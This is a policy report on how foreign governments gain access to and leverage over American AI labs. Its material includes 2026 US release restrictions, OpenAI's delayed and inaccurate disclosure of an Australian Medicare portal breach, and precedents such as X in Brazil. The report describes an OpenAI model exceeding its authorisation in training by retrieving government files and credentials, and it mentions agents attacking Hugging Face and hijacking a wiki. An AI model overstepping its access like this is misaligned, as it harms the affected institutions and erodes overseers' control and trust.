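A foreign government has much less recourse against an informal request than against a directive, because it cannot sue and may learn of the request only from a newspaper. About two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as short-term. It was free to refuse, but it had just seen the administration issue a directive to Anthropic.

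The executive order Trump signed on 2 June was meant to make early testing more orderly through a voluntary process in which labs would share certain models with the government 30 days before general release. Trump also said the process would not become a licensing regime. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the process did not yet exist, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The order could deprive foreign testers of early access even if everyone follows it. If American officials used all 30 days before letting anyone else in, UK AISI would receive the model on the day of its release. The government also keeps secret the capability threshold above which the order applies, as RUSI notes, so a foreign institute cannot tell in advance which models it may have to wait for.

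Labs first staged releases on their own initiative. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to study the risks, and with Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided who needed Mythos most. *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a Next Web article that cites CNBC, reports that by August the government had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. An Australian agency that wants to join Glasswing may therefore have to convince US officials as well as Anthropic.

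Dean Ball, who once advised Trump on AI strategy, expects the US government to end up licensing AI models informally, "with no consistent rules". A host country could plan more easily under strict rules, because it would know when to expect a model and what it had to do to qualify.

### The American security argument

The United States had a serious reason to be careful. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If someone found a reliable way around them, an attacker could use the model against hospitals or power stations until Anthropic noticed. A government that hears of such a weakness may have to act before it knows how serious it is. One peer argued this in the House of Lords, saying Washington had used the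 laws it had to act urgently on a security flaw. Mayer Brown doubted the legal reasoning but also found that public evidence supported the worry about foreign military intelligence.

This weakness seems to have been minor. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic stood to gain a lot from this result, but CAISI's researchers also judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order took Mythos 5 away from people using it to repair software, so it probably delayed some of the security work it was meant to protect.

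The September request had a better rationale in principle. A model that finds software flaws will find them in American systems too, and every extra organisation with early access could leak or misuse it. It makes sense for the lab's host country to repair its own systems first. This can justify a delay of a few days or weeks, but not the release of a model to American customers before the British have tested it. UK AISI had found flaws in American products that American companies then fixed, so excluding it also removed a check that protected Americans. Chatham House had argued in July that restrictions on foreign safety institutes weaken the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

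### Whether relationships restored British access

On a hopeful reading, Britain's relationships led to the October reversal. A minister known to both the White House and the labs asked for a change and got it within weeks. A country without such contacts might have waited much longer, or never learned why its testers had stopped receiving models. UK AISI's record probably helped too, since Narayan could argue that its tests made American models safer.

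The June case counts against this reading. Britain lobbied the same White House then and got nothing, regaining Fable 5 only when everyone else did, even though its institute and memoranda were just as good as in October. But Britain asked for more in June. It wanted an exemption from a formal order during a security scare, while in the autumn it asked only for early access for one trusted institute. Relationships may help with a small request but do little against an order that the president's advisers regard as urgent.

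The less hopeful reading is that Britain has access only as long as the US government allows it. The administration made its September request informally and dropped it without publishing any rule that would prevent another. Narayan's own caution fits this reading. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) made a broader version of the argument in June, describing access that depends on negotiation as "managed dependency".

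Both readings can be right, because good relationships can influence how Washington uses its discretion without limiting it. On present evidence, though, it is safer to plan around the second. A country loses little by preparing for another suspension that never comes, but it may neglect its own defences if it assumes its access is secure. The hopeful reading would be stronger if the US government gave allies a written guarantee, which some researchers want them to negotiate, or if Britain got early access to a model that Washington had restricted for everyone else abroad.

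### What the local offices could do

The labs' local offices play no part in the published accounts of either case. They had little chance to act in June, because the letter reached Anthropic when it was already Saturday morning in Tokyo and Sydney, and head office had to comply at once. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so a Japanese employee in Tokyo was barred from using Fable 5, just as Japanese officials were.

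There is also no sign that local offices helped to restore access. In Britain, a minister did the lobbying. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, whether or not a country had an Anthropic office. Mythos 5 came back to American organisations first, and Anthropic announced no priority for Japan, India or Australia.

A local office could still help in a smaller way. Staff who know the local safety institute could tell it promptly that a model is being withheld and, if their lawyers agree, that the US government asked the lab to withhold it. British officials would have found that useful in early September, when Anthropic appeared to be acting alone. Foreign sales also give a lab a reason to argue for its customers abroad, and Anthropic worked to restore access for its foreign users. But it would have had that reason wherever its salespeople were based, and Lutnick made the final decision.

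## How the labs answered after harm in Australia and Canada

No American order prevents a lab from telling a host government that one of its models has been involved in harm, so the lab decides whom to tell and when. A local office is therefore more likely to be useful after an incident than in a dispute with Washington. OpenAI has faced this decision in Australia and Canada, and in both countries the authorities did not receive the information for months.

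### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. During internal training, OpenAI had given the model the task of finding out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), when the model had trouble finding the figures, it took actions that the company had not authorised. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI says the model did not see any individual's medical records.

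OpenAI did not notice the breach until August, when it was reviewing old training runs. It had begun the review after its agents attacked the American AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. By then, 84 days had passed since the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of them.

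OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the affected agencies a full account. But the account it eventually emailed them was wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of this, then said publicly 18 days later that the model had retrieved some. An agency that knows an intruder may have its passwords can change them the same day, so a short warning in August would have been more useful than the longer one in September.

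The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and Services Australia's staff saw it the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate that day. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian.

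Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Richard Marles, standing in for him, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The tabled emails show government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

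OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies in ways the company had not authorised. *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. OpenAI told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, when the Medicare breach was already in the news, because it had judged the institute's incident too minor to require disclosure.

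### What the Sydney office knew and did

It is not publicly known whether anyone in OpenAI's Sydney office had heard about the breach before 10 September. The notice came from the company's security team and arrived at mid-morning San Francisco time, the middle of the night in Sydney. This suggests that head office sent it without asking local staff to deliver it, though those staff may have known it was coming.

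OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than the public inbox to which it sent the bad news. Nine months earlier, in December 2025, Kate Pounder, who was working for OpenAI, had written directly to a group that included a Treasury contact. She attached drafts of a press release and a blog post for an announcement the next day. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), released the emails under freedom-of-information law.

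The most innocent explanation is that the security team followed the usual practice for reporting a flaw in someone else's software, which is to write to this kind of address. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own model, and an agency would want to hear about that from someone with authority to answer questions. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. If they met before 10 September, the government missed a chance to hear about it from the head of the company.

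OpenAI had set up its Sydney office to serve customers, but a phone call from the office to a senior official could still have saved much of the nine days the news took to travel through the government. The call could not have shortened the 84 days before that unless someone at head office had told the Sydney staff sooner.

### The hearings

Two parliamentary committees wanted to question the labs. One was a Greens-led Senate inquiry that was already studying how AI and data centres affect Australian communities, water and energy. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in writing to appear in Canberra on 1 October, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither man attended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that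 both companies said the invitation had come too late and that Anthropic asked for another date.

Both labs instead sent executives to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which met in Sydney on 6 October under a Labor chair, Jo Briskey. That committee had not asked for either chief executive (Stan, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia for the inquiry (The Queenslander, *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up*, 2026). The two labs were willing to face parliament, but they avoided the committee whose chair had asked for their most senior people and had the least reason to be friendly.

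OpenAI's witness was Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had launched its Sydney office. He began by apologising and said the company's response "was not good enough". In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) took Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but noted that Altman would have drawn far more attention.

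Kwon told the committee that in future OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even if it had only partial information, and send regular updates. It would also make sure several parts of a government were told. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor new models more closely during training. He said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere.

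Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A reporting law can punish a lab that finds a breach and stays silent, but it does little about a lab that avoids bad news by searching less or not at all. Searching can also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to search its old records.

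Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international special envoy and a former American ambassador to Australia. Orr said the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have told the government about any breach it found "within a matter of days or sooner", and he welcomed mandatory reporting. His statement about timing is more specific than anything in Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, which has no clause on incidents. But Anthropic has not had to act on it in Australia, and Orr had an obvious interest in making his company look better than its rival.

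### What OpenAI promised Australia

OpenAI had already published a written apology on 28 September, five days after Albanese's announcement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said it wanted to help Australia develop practical ways for governments and developers to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. It had added network restrictions and more monitoring to its research systems.

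OpenAI also made several promises only to Australia. It would give the affected agencies dedicated support and set up a taskforce of independent Australian experts. The taskforce is due to propose better reporting rules and ways to secure government systems before the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments and businesses would receive credits from a US$1 billion fund that OpenAI had created to help organisations defend essential services.

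Some of these promises require more of OpenAI than others. The taskforce can only make recommendations, and OpenAI decides how to respond to those about its own conduct. The credits could help protect hospitals and power grids, but they also introduce more Australian organisations to OpenAI's products. OpenAI did not create the fund specifically for Australia, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that most of the fund's spending so far had been in the United States.

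Albanese called OpenAI "constructive and open" the day after the apology, but his government continued to examine whether the company had broken the law and said it would pursue criminal charges if it could.

### Whom the parliament could compel

Altman and Amodei could decline because the Senate inquiry had invited rather than summoned them. Australian committees usually begin with an invitation, but they can also order people to give evidence. This power comes from section 49 of the constitution, which gives each house of parliament the powers that the British House of Commons had in 1901, except where Australian law has since changed them. Senate committees can use it under the Senate's standing orders, and a joint committee normally receives it in the resolution that creates the committee.

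Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a house of Parliament can punish someone who defies a summons without a reasonable excuse. The maximum penalty is six months in prison, or a fine of A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. A prison term would worry a manager, but the company fine is far too small to influence a frontier lab.

A summons has no practical force against someone who stays abroad, so the Senate could not make Altman and Amodei appear while they remained in the United States, though it could embarrass them. It could have summoned either man if he had visited Australia. Kwon and Orr travelled to Sydney voluntarily, but once they were there, a committee with the usual powers could have ordered them to return for more questions before they flew home.

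The parliament could also have summoned the staff of either lab's Sydney office. This is an advantage of a local office, because a committee may have nobody to summon if a company has no employees in the country. A committee can also demand documents from a local subsidiary, but it would get only what the local staff know and hold. A sales manager in Sydney could explain which officials the company had spoken to, and perhaps who had decided against phoning them. The records of what the security team found in August were probably in San Francisco, as were the people who could explain why it waited.

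The committee got a better witness by asking than it could have got by compulsion, because Kwon could speak for the whole company and make promises on its behalf. The threat to summon a local manager might still help persuade a lab to send someone senior, since few companies would want a salesperson to answer for a security failure on live television. There is no sign that either committee made such a threat.

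### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the much graver Canadian case, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal after the shooting.

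OpenAI's failure to report the attacker in Canada is easier to understand than its four weeks of silence about Medicare in Australia, though it had far worse consequences. In Australia OpenAI only had to report something its own model had done, whereas in Canada it had to judge what a user might do. A lab that reports too little may miss a killer, but one that reports every violent message will send police to the homes of novelists and of people in distress who pose no danger to others.

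Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called senior OpenAI staff to Ottawa later that month. A Canadian minister has no legal power to make a company's employees attend a meeting, though the press described this as a summons. OpenAI's representatives came, and Solomon said afterwards that he was disappointed they had not brought substantial new safety measures.

Within days, OpenAI sent the government a letter describing its changes. It had loosened its criteria for going to the police, so that a user no longer had to reveal a target, method and time before staff would make a referral. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria. The company also said it would set up a direct contact for Canadian police and try harder to catch banned users who opened new accounts, as the attacker had done. Altman then met Solomon and made further commitments.

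Altman also apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police, according to the blog post *OpenAI's Altman Apologizes for Delayed Reporting of Troubling ChatGPT Activity* (2026). His letter of apology is dated 23 April, about ten weeks after the shooting. *Cooperator Submission* (Mantooth, 2026), a filing to Florida's attorney general, cites CBC News for this date.

### Comparing the responses

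| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's local presence | Sydney office, mainly serving customers | No working office |
| Harm | Access to non-public government files | Eight deaths, caused by a user OpenAI had banned |
| Notice to the authorities | 84 days after the breach and at least 29 after OpenAI found it | None in the eight months between the ban and the shooting |
| How the public found out | Announcement by the prime minister | Newspaper report |
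| Most senior response | Chief strategy officer at a public hearing | Chief executive in a meeting with the minister and a letter of apology |
| Time to a public apology | Five days after the announcement | About ten weeks after the shooting |
| Promises for that country | Expert taskforce, support for agencies, cyber-defence credits | Direct contact for police |
| Promises with wider effect | Faster notice, review of old tests, closer monitoring | Looser criteria for telling police, better detection of returning users |

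OpenAI gave Canada a more senior response than Australia, even though it had an office in Sydney and none in Canada. Altman met a Canadian minister and signed the apology himself. He skipped the Australian Senate's hearing and left the public apology to Kwon, although he heard Albanese's "extreme concern" directly. If a local office were the main source of a government's influence after an incident, Australia should have received the more senior response.

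The comparison is imperfect because a chief executive has far stronger reasons to apologise for a failure that preceded eight deaths than for the theft of health statistics. OpenAI might also have responded to Canada faster if it had had an office in Toronto. But the Canadian case shows that a government can bring a lab's chief executive to a meeting and obtain changes to the lab's procedures even when the lab has no office in the country.

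The most important changes in both cases applied beyond the country that was harmed. OpenAI's monitoring during training protects websites in every country, and Kwon's promise of immediate notice was not limited to Australians. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with its agents, and it is unlikely that most were told because OpenAI had an office nearby. The search that uncovered the Australian breaches began with an attack on an American company.

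### Why OpenAI made concessions

Publicity best explains the timing of the apologies. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for about six weeks when Albanese announced it, and apologised publicly five days later. It acted similarly in Germany, where it confirmed that its agents had hijacked a wiki only after Reuters revealed it (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. On 5 September OpenAI conceded that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The email to Services Australia followed within days. Embarrassment over Germany may have hastened it, though OpenAI could have been about to send it anyway.

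The threat of legislation explains OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting better than publicity does, since OpenAI could have apologised without endorsing a new law. Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027, and by 29 September the press expected these to include mandatory reporting of rogue agents. Kwon endorsed the idea a week later. Anthropic endorsed it at the same hearing, although it had no Australian breach to apologise for. Both companies may think such a law is sensible. They also had little to gain by opposing one that was probably coming, and supporters of a law usually have more say in its details.

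OpenAI also had commercial interests to protect in Australia. The country is among its ten largest markets for paid subscribers, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) adds that Australia's land and renewable energy make it attractive for data centres, which already face local opposition. In an August survey, before the breach became public, 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 percent as an opportunity, Pearlman reports. These interests probably explain the taskforce and the credits, which do more for OpenAI's standing in Australia than for the safety of its models.

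The Sydney office's effect is hard to separate from that of the Australian market, though the office may have influenced the form of OpenAI's response. Staff who knew Australian politics could have advised head office to fly in a senior executive, choose the joint committee over the Senate inquiry, and put local experts on the taskforce. But OpenAI would have had the same reasons to apologise if it had served its Australian customers from Singapore, and the office did not prevent the failure that made an apology necessary.

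Emails between OpenAI's Sydney and San Francisco offices could change this assessment, particularly if they showed that local staff urged head office in August to warn the government. The next incident will be a fairer test of the Sydney office, because Kwon has now promised immediate notice through several channels. If local staff phone the Australian government within a day or two, while a country without an office waits for an email, the office will have given Australia an advantage. Australia's planned regulator would make the office's effect harder to judge, since OpenAI might then be calling because the law required it.

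## Earlier cases where a local office was the pressure point

Australia's parliament could have summoned the staff of OpenAI's Sydney office, but those employees probably had neither the records nor the authority to explain what had gone wrong. Governments had already faced this problem with social networks and app stores. Brazil, India and Russia went much further than a summons and put pressure on companies' local staff or bank accounts. Ireland became the main privacy regulator for much of the industry because the companies had put their European headquarters there.

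### What an office gives a government

A local office gives a court someone to serve with papers. If a company has nobody in the country, the court must usually ask a foreign court to deliver them. When the Brazilian Supreme Court judge Moraes (2024) ruled against X (formerly Twitter), he quoted a legal commentary saying that such requests are so difficult that they often make a lawsuit unworkable. Brazil's civil code therefore requires a foreign company authorised to operate there to keep a permanent representative, who can accept court papers and settle any question on its behalf.

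When a company has local staff and assets, a country can punish it for ignoring legal papers. Police can question employees, and in some countries a judge can fine them or order their arrest because the company disobeyed. A court can also freeze the local company's bank accounts and take unpaid fines from them.

Even when a company has a local office, its parent abroad may hold the data and make the decisions. X's Brazilian subsidiary promoted the network and earned money from it. An Irish company owned all but one of the subsidiary's 509,185,000 shares, and a Delaware company owned the other. X said its Brazilian staff had no control over which posts it blocked, according to the Washington Examiner's *X closes Brazil office, citing judge’s ‘censorship orders’*. If that was true, pressure on those staff could work only indirectly, by making the people in charge abroad worry about their colleagues,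 their money or their future in Brazil.

### Brazil and X

In 2024 the judge, Alexandre de Moraes, was investigating groups accused of spreading false news and hate speech during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency. He ordered X to suspend several accounts, including a senator's, and X refused. X then published a document, apparently signed by Moraes, threatening its legal representative, the lawyer Rachel Villa Nova, with arrest and a fine of R$20,000 (US$3,653) a day. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that the court would neither confirm nor deny that the document was genuine.

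X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying it wanted to protect its staff. Brazilians could still use the network, so X had given up very little. Moraes concluded that X had closed the office to keep disobeying the court. On 28 August he gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the network in Brazil. According to Fortune (2024), the block affected about 20 million users, and the judges who upheld it also approved a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a virtual private network to evade it.

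Moraes had meanwhile frozen the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, a satellite internet provider. He held Starlink jointly liable because Elon Musk owned both. Starlink said it had nothing to do with the case, but another judge rejected its appeal. *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024) reports that Starlink also reversed its position and agreed to enforce the block.

On 11 September Moraes ordered the banks to transfer R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to the treasury. According to the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco, R$7.28 million came from X and R$11.07 million from Starlink. X's accounts covered only 40 percent of the fines, presumably because they did not hold enough. The banks confirmed the transfer the next day, and Moraes unfroze the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). He kept X blocked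 because it still had no representative and had not suspended the user accounts at issue.

X did both by 21 September, Brasil de Fato reported. X reappointed Villa Nova, the lawyer whom Moraes had reportedly threatened. Moraes then demanded another R$10 million because X had become available again during the block through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. He also demanded R$300,000 from Villa Nova personally. X agreed on 1 October to pay everything, according to Richter (2024) in *X informs Supreme Court of commitment to pay BRL 28.6M in fines*. The total was about US$5.2 million. X sent the last payment to the wrong bank account and had to correct it before Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

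The threat to Villa Nova made X leave rather than obey, and the seizure got the fines paid but did not get the accounts suspended. The block probably mattered most, because Brazil was a large market for X. An anthropologist quoted in Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) said Brazil generates the second-most data on the network of any country. Still, X had told a Brazilian news outlet that it had blocked 223 accounts on Brazilian court orders since 2020, so routine enforcement seems to have worked for years while X had an office, until Musk decided to fight the orders.

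The closure also hurt former employees who had no part in the dispute. They said X had told them it could not pay all it owed because of the freeze on Starlink, according to Global Voices' *What you need to know about the X (formerly Twitter) situation* (2024).

Brazil has since applied the same rule to other companies. In February 2025 Moraes gave the video platform Rumble 48 hours to name a representative or face suspension (Supremo Tribunal Federal's *PET 9935* (2025)). In June 2026 the full court confirmed that social networks must keep a representative in the country (ABC Color's *El Supremo obliga a las redes sociales a tener representante legal* (2026)).

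The United States sanctioned Moraes personally in July 2025, freezing any assets he had under American control. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes that US officials cited his orders to American social media companies, along with pre-trial detentions they considered unjust. Agência Brasil (2025) reports that they also objected to Bolsonaro's trial, so Moraes might have faced sanctions even without the dispute over X. The United States lifted the sanctions in December.

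### India and Twitter

From 26 May 2021, India's rules required each large social network to have a chief compliance officer, a contact for the police and an officer for users' complaints, all living in India. The compliance officer could face prosecution if the company neglected its legal duties. Twitter objected to this personal liability, according to ThePrint's *Concerned about ‘potential threat to freedom of expression’*.

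Two days before the deadline, a special unit of the Delhi police went to Twitter's offices in Delhi and nearby Gurgaon. Twitter had recently labelled a tweet by a ruling-party spokesman "manipulated media". Entrepreneur reported that the police said they had come to find out whom to serve with a notice, because Twitter's India head had given ambiguous replies. The offices were shut because of the pandemic, and lawyers cited in JURIST's *India dispatches* (2021) pointed out that the police could have used email or the post. The visit probably frightened the staff, though it could hardly have produced any evidence.

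Twitter missed the deadline for all three appointments, a minister later told parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2021). On 5 June the government sent it "one last notice", addressed to a company lawyer in the United States. In it, the government objected that the officer Twitter had named to handle users' complaints was not its employee, according to Entrackr.

The government's strongest threat concerned Twitter's safe harbour, the immunity that protects a platform from liability for what its users post. In July the ministry told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost this immunity by breaking the rules (Garg 2021, *Due To Non-Compliance with IT Rules 2021 Twitter's Safe Harbour Immunity*). It was doubtful whether the ministry could decide this, because a company claims safe harbour as a defence in court and a judge would normally rule on it case by case. But the doubt itself put Twitter at risk,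 since anyone offended by a tweet could now try to have the company prosecuted.

Police in the state of Uttar Pradesh had already opened such a case over a video of an assault. Their complaint named Twitter's American and Indian companies but no employee, according to the legal group SFLC.in. They still ordered Twitter's India head to appear for questioning. A court in Karnataka, where he lived, quashed the order in July, partly because the police had not established that the Indian company had any control over what people posted.

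Twitter gave way and hired permanent staff for all three posts. On 10 August the government told the Delhi court that Twitter was complying. India had achieved this in eleven weeks without blocking the network. Twitter also moved its India head to a job in the United States in August.

The rule gave Indian police and users someone to contact, which was a reasonable aim. But the government was also asking Twitter to remove criticism of it, and the compliance officer would be easy to threaten if the company refused. The same employee would receive both honest complaints about child abuse and requests meant to protect a minister.

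### Russia, Google and Apple

Russia showed how much a government can get by threatening staff. In August 2021 its internet regulator ordered Google and Apple to remove an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app recommended the candidate in each district with the best chance of beating the ruling party. On 16 September the regulator threatened both companies with fines. Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021) reports that their representatives attended a meeting of a commission of the upper house of parliament that day but could not say what the companies would do.

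Google and Apple removed the app from their Russian stores the next morning, as three days of voting began. Meduza (2021) relayed a New York Times report that Russian authorities had threatened individual Google employees by name. RFE/RL reported that sources of the news agency AFP described threats of serious criminal charges and arrest. Both companies had resisted the regulator's original order for almost a month and gave way the day after the regulator threatened fines, so that threat may have played a part too.

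*Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021) quotes a Navalny aide who accused the companies of giving in to blackmail. It is hard to blame them for protecting their staff. They also limited the damage, because people outside Russia could still download the app.

Russia could do this without its new local-presence law because Google already had staff in Moscow. Vladimir Putin had signed the law in July 2021, but it did not require foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open an office there until January 2022. The law would have given the government similar power over companies that had no office in Russia.

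Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, called such rules "hostage-taking laws", according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. Germany also had one, to deal with hate speech. The risk to staff therefore depends heavily on the country's courts and police, but it exists in democracies too. A Brazilian judge fined a lawyer personally, and Indian police summoned a manager over a video that strangers had posted.

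Google's experience in Russia showed that threats to assets have a limit. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's local subsidiary. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy, and Google moved most of its staff out of the country, but Russians went on using its free services. Google lost the money in the account and some equipment, and Russia could no longer threaten the employees who had left.

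### Ireland and the European headquarters

Ireland's power over technology companies came from EU law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. Facebook, Google, Apple, Twitter and later TikTok had theirs in Ireland. The data protection regulator of a country of about five million people therefore led most of the important investigations into how these companies handled the data of hundreds of millions of Europeans.

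The lead regulator, in this case Ireland's, investigates and must send a draft decision to the regulators of the other countries concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the Irish regulator rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The maximum fine is usually 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which is far more than most local subsidiaries own.

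Critics soon complained that Ireland was too slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had left 98 percent of its major European cases unresolved. The regulator disputed the counting method. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained in 2013 about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and his complaint led to a fine only in 2023.

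The other regulators also thought Ireland's proposed fines were too low. In several cases the board made it raise them, sometimes many times over.

| Company and subject | Year of decision | Fine Ireland first proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach | 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users | 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
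| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising | January 2023 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the United States | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The commission is legally independent, and there is no public proof that Irish ministers told it to be lenient. The government would have had good reason to keep foreign companies happy, since they pay most of Ireland's corporation tax and employ many thousands of people in Dublin. The commission blamed the delays on complicated cases and the need for procedures that would survive an appeal. It was also new to policing companies with far more lawyers than it had.

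Ireland did resist some of the pressure from its neighbours. When the board told the commission to investigate Meta's use of data further, the commission sued to overturn the instruction and lost in January 2025. By then it was imposing large fines without being forced to. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, and no other regulator objected to the draft decision. Companies have appealed against most of the biggest fines, and Ireland cannot collect the money until those appeals end.

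Ireland's experience partly supports the worry that a host country becomes lenient, but it also shows that other countries can correct this. France, Germany and the others had citizens to protect and fewer jobs to lose, and EU law let them overrule Ireland. No Asia-Pacific country has a comparable right to overrule Singapore or Japan if either is too lenient with a lab.

Opening a local office can also change which regulator oversees a company. Italy's privacy regulator investigated ChatGPT while OpenAI had no main base in the EU. After OpenAI made an Irish company responsible for European users' data in 2024, the Italian regulator sent its file to its Irish counterpart to investigate any continuing breaches. Companies usually choose where to put a headquarters for tax and staffing reasons, but the location also helps determine their regulator.

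### What carries over to AI labs

Local offices make it easier to serve legal papers on AI labs, almost as much as they did in the earlier cases. An Australian or Korean regulator can send a demand to a lab's local company and question its staff, if the law allows it. This would help in an ordinary dispute, such as one over a customer's data, where the lab expects to comply but would otherwise be slow to do so. Requiring labs without a local office to appoint a representative could have the same effect.

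Seizing money will probably work less well. Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices in Asia-Pacific mostly sell software from rented premises, and some of their customers may pay a company abroad. Even X's Brazilian company, which had been running for more than a decade, could not cover a bill of about US$3 million, and Moraes took the rest from Starlink, another of Musk's companies. A court might try to collect from Google DeepMind's parent in the same way, since Google has large businesses in all the host countries, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no obvious equivalent. Microsoft and Amazon own shares in the labs and sell their models, but those ties are much weaker than Musk's control over Starlink.

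India's threat to remove legal immunity may not work against AI labs either. Safe harbour protects a platform from liability for what other people write, but a lab's own model produces the answers users see. Courts in many countries have yet to decide whether labs have any immunity that a government could threaten to remove.

A bigger difference is what the government wants. Brazil and Russia asked companies to remove accounts or an app within one country. An engineer abroad could do this in minutes, and officials could check the result on a phone. A safety institute that wants a new model before release, or the records of an accident during training, cannot easily tell whether it has received everything. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal stayed secret for almost three months, and threatening an employee in Sydney would not have helped while the government did not know about the breach.

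Local staff may also be unable to supply what a government demands. If a Tokyo court had ordered an Anthropic employee to provide access to Fable 5 during the American export controls of June 2026, the employee could not have complied. The court could have punished the employee, but the employee's bosses in San Francisco would still have faced criminal charges if they had agreed to provide access.

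X took one day to announce that it was closing its office, and a lab could leave Sydney or Seoul almost as quickly. A larger office, such as the one OpenAI plans in Singapore, gives the host more leverage because it is harder to abandon. But the host would also lose more jobs if the office closed, so it has more reason not to use that leverage.

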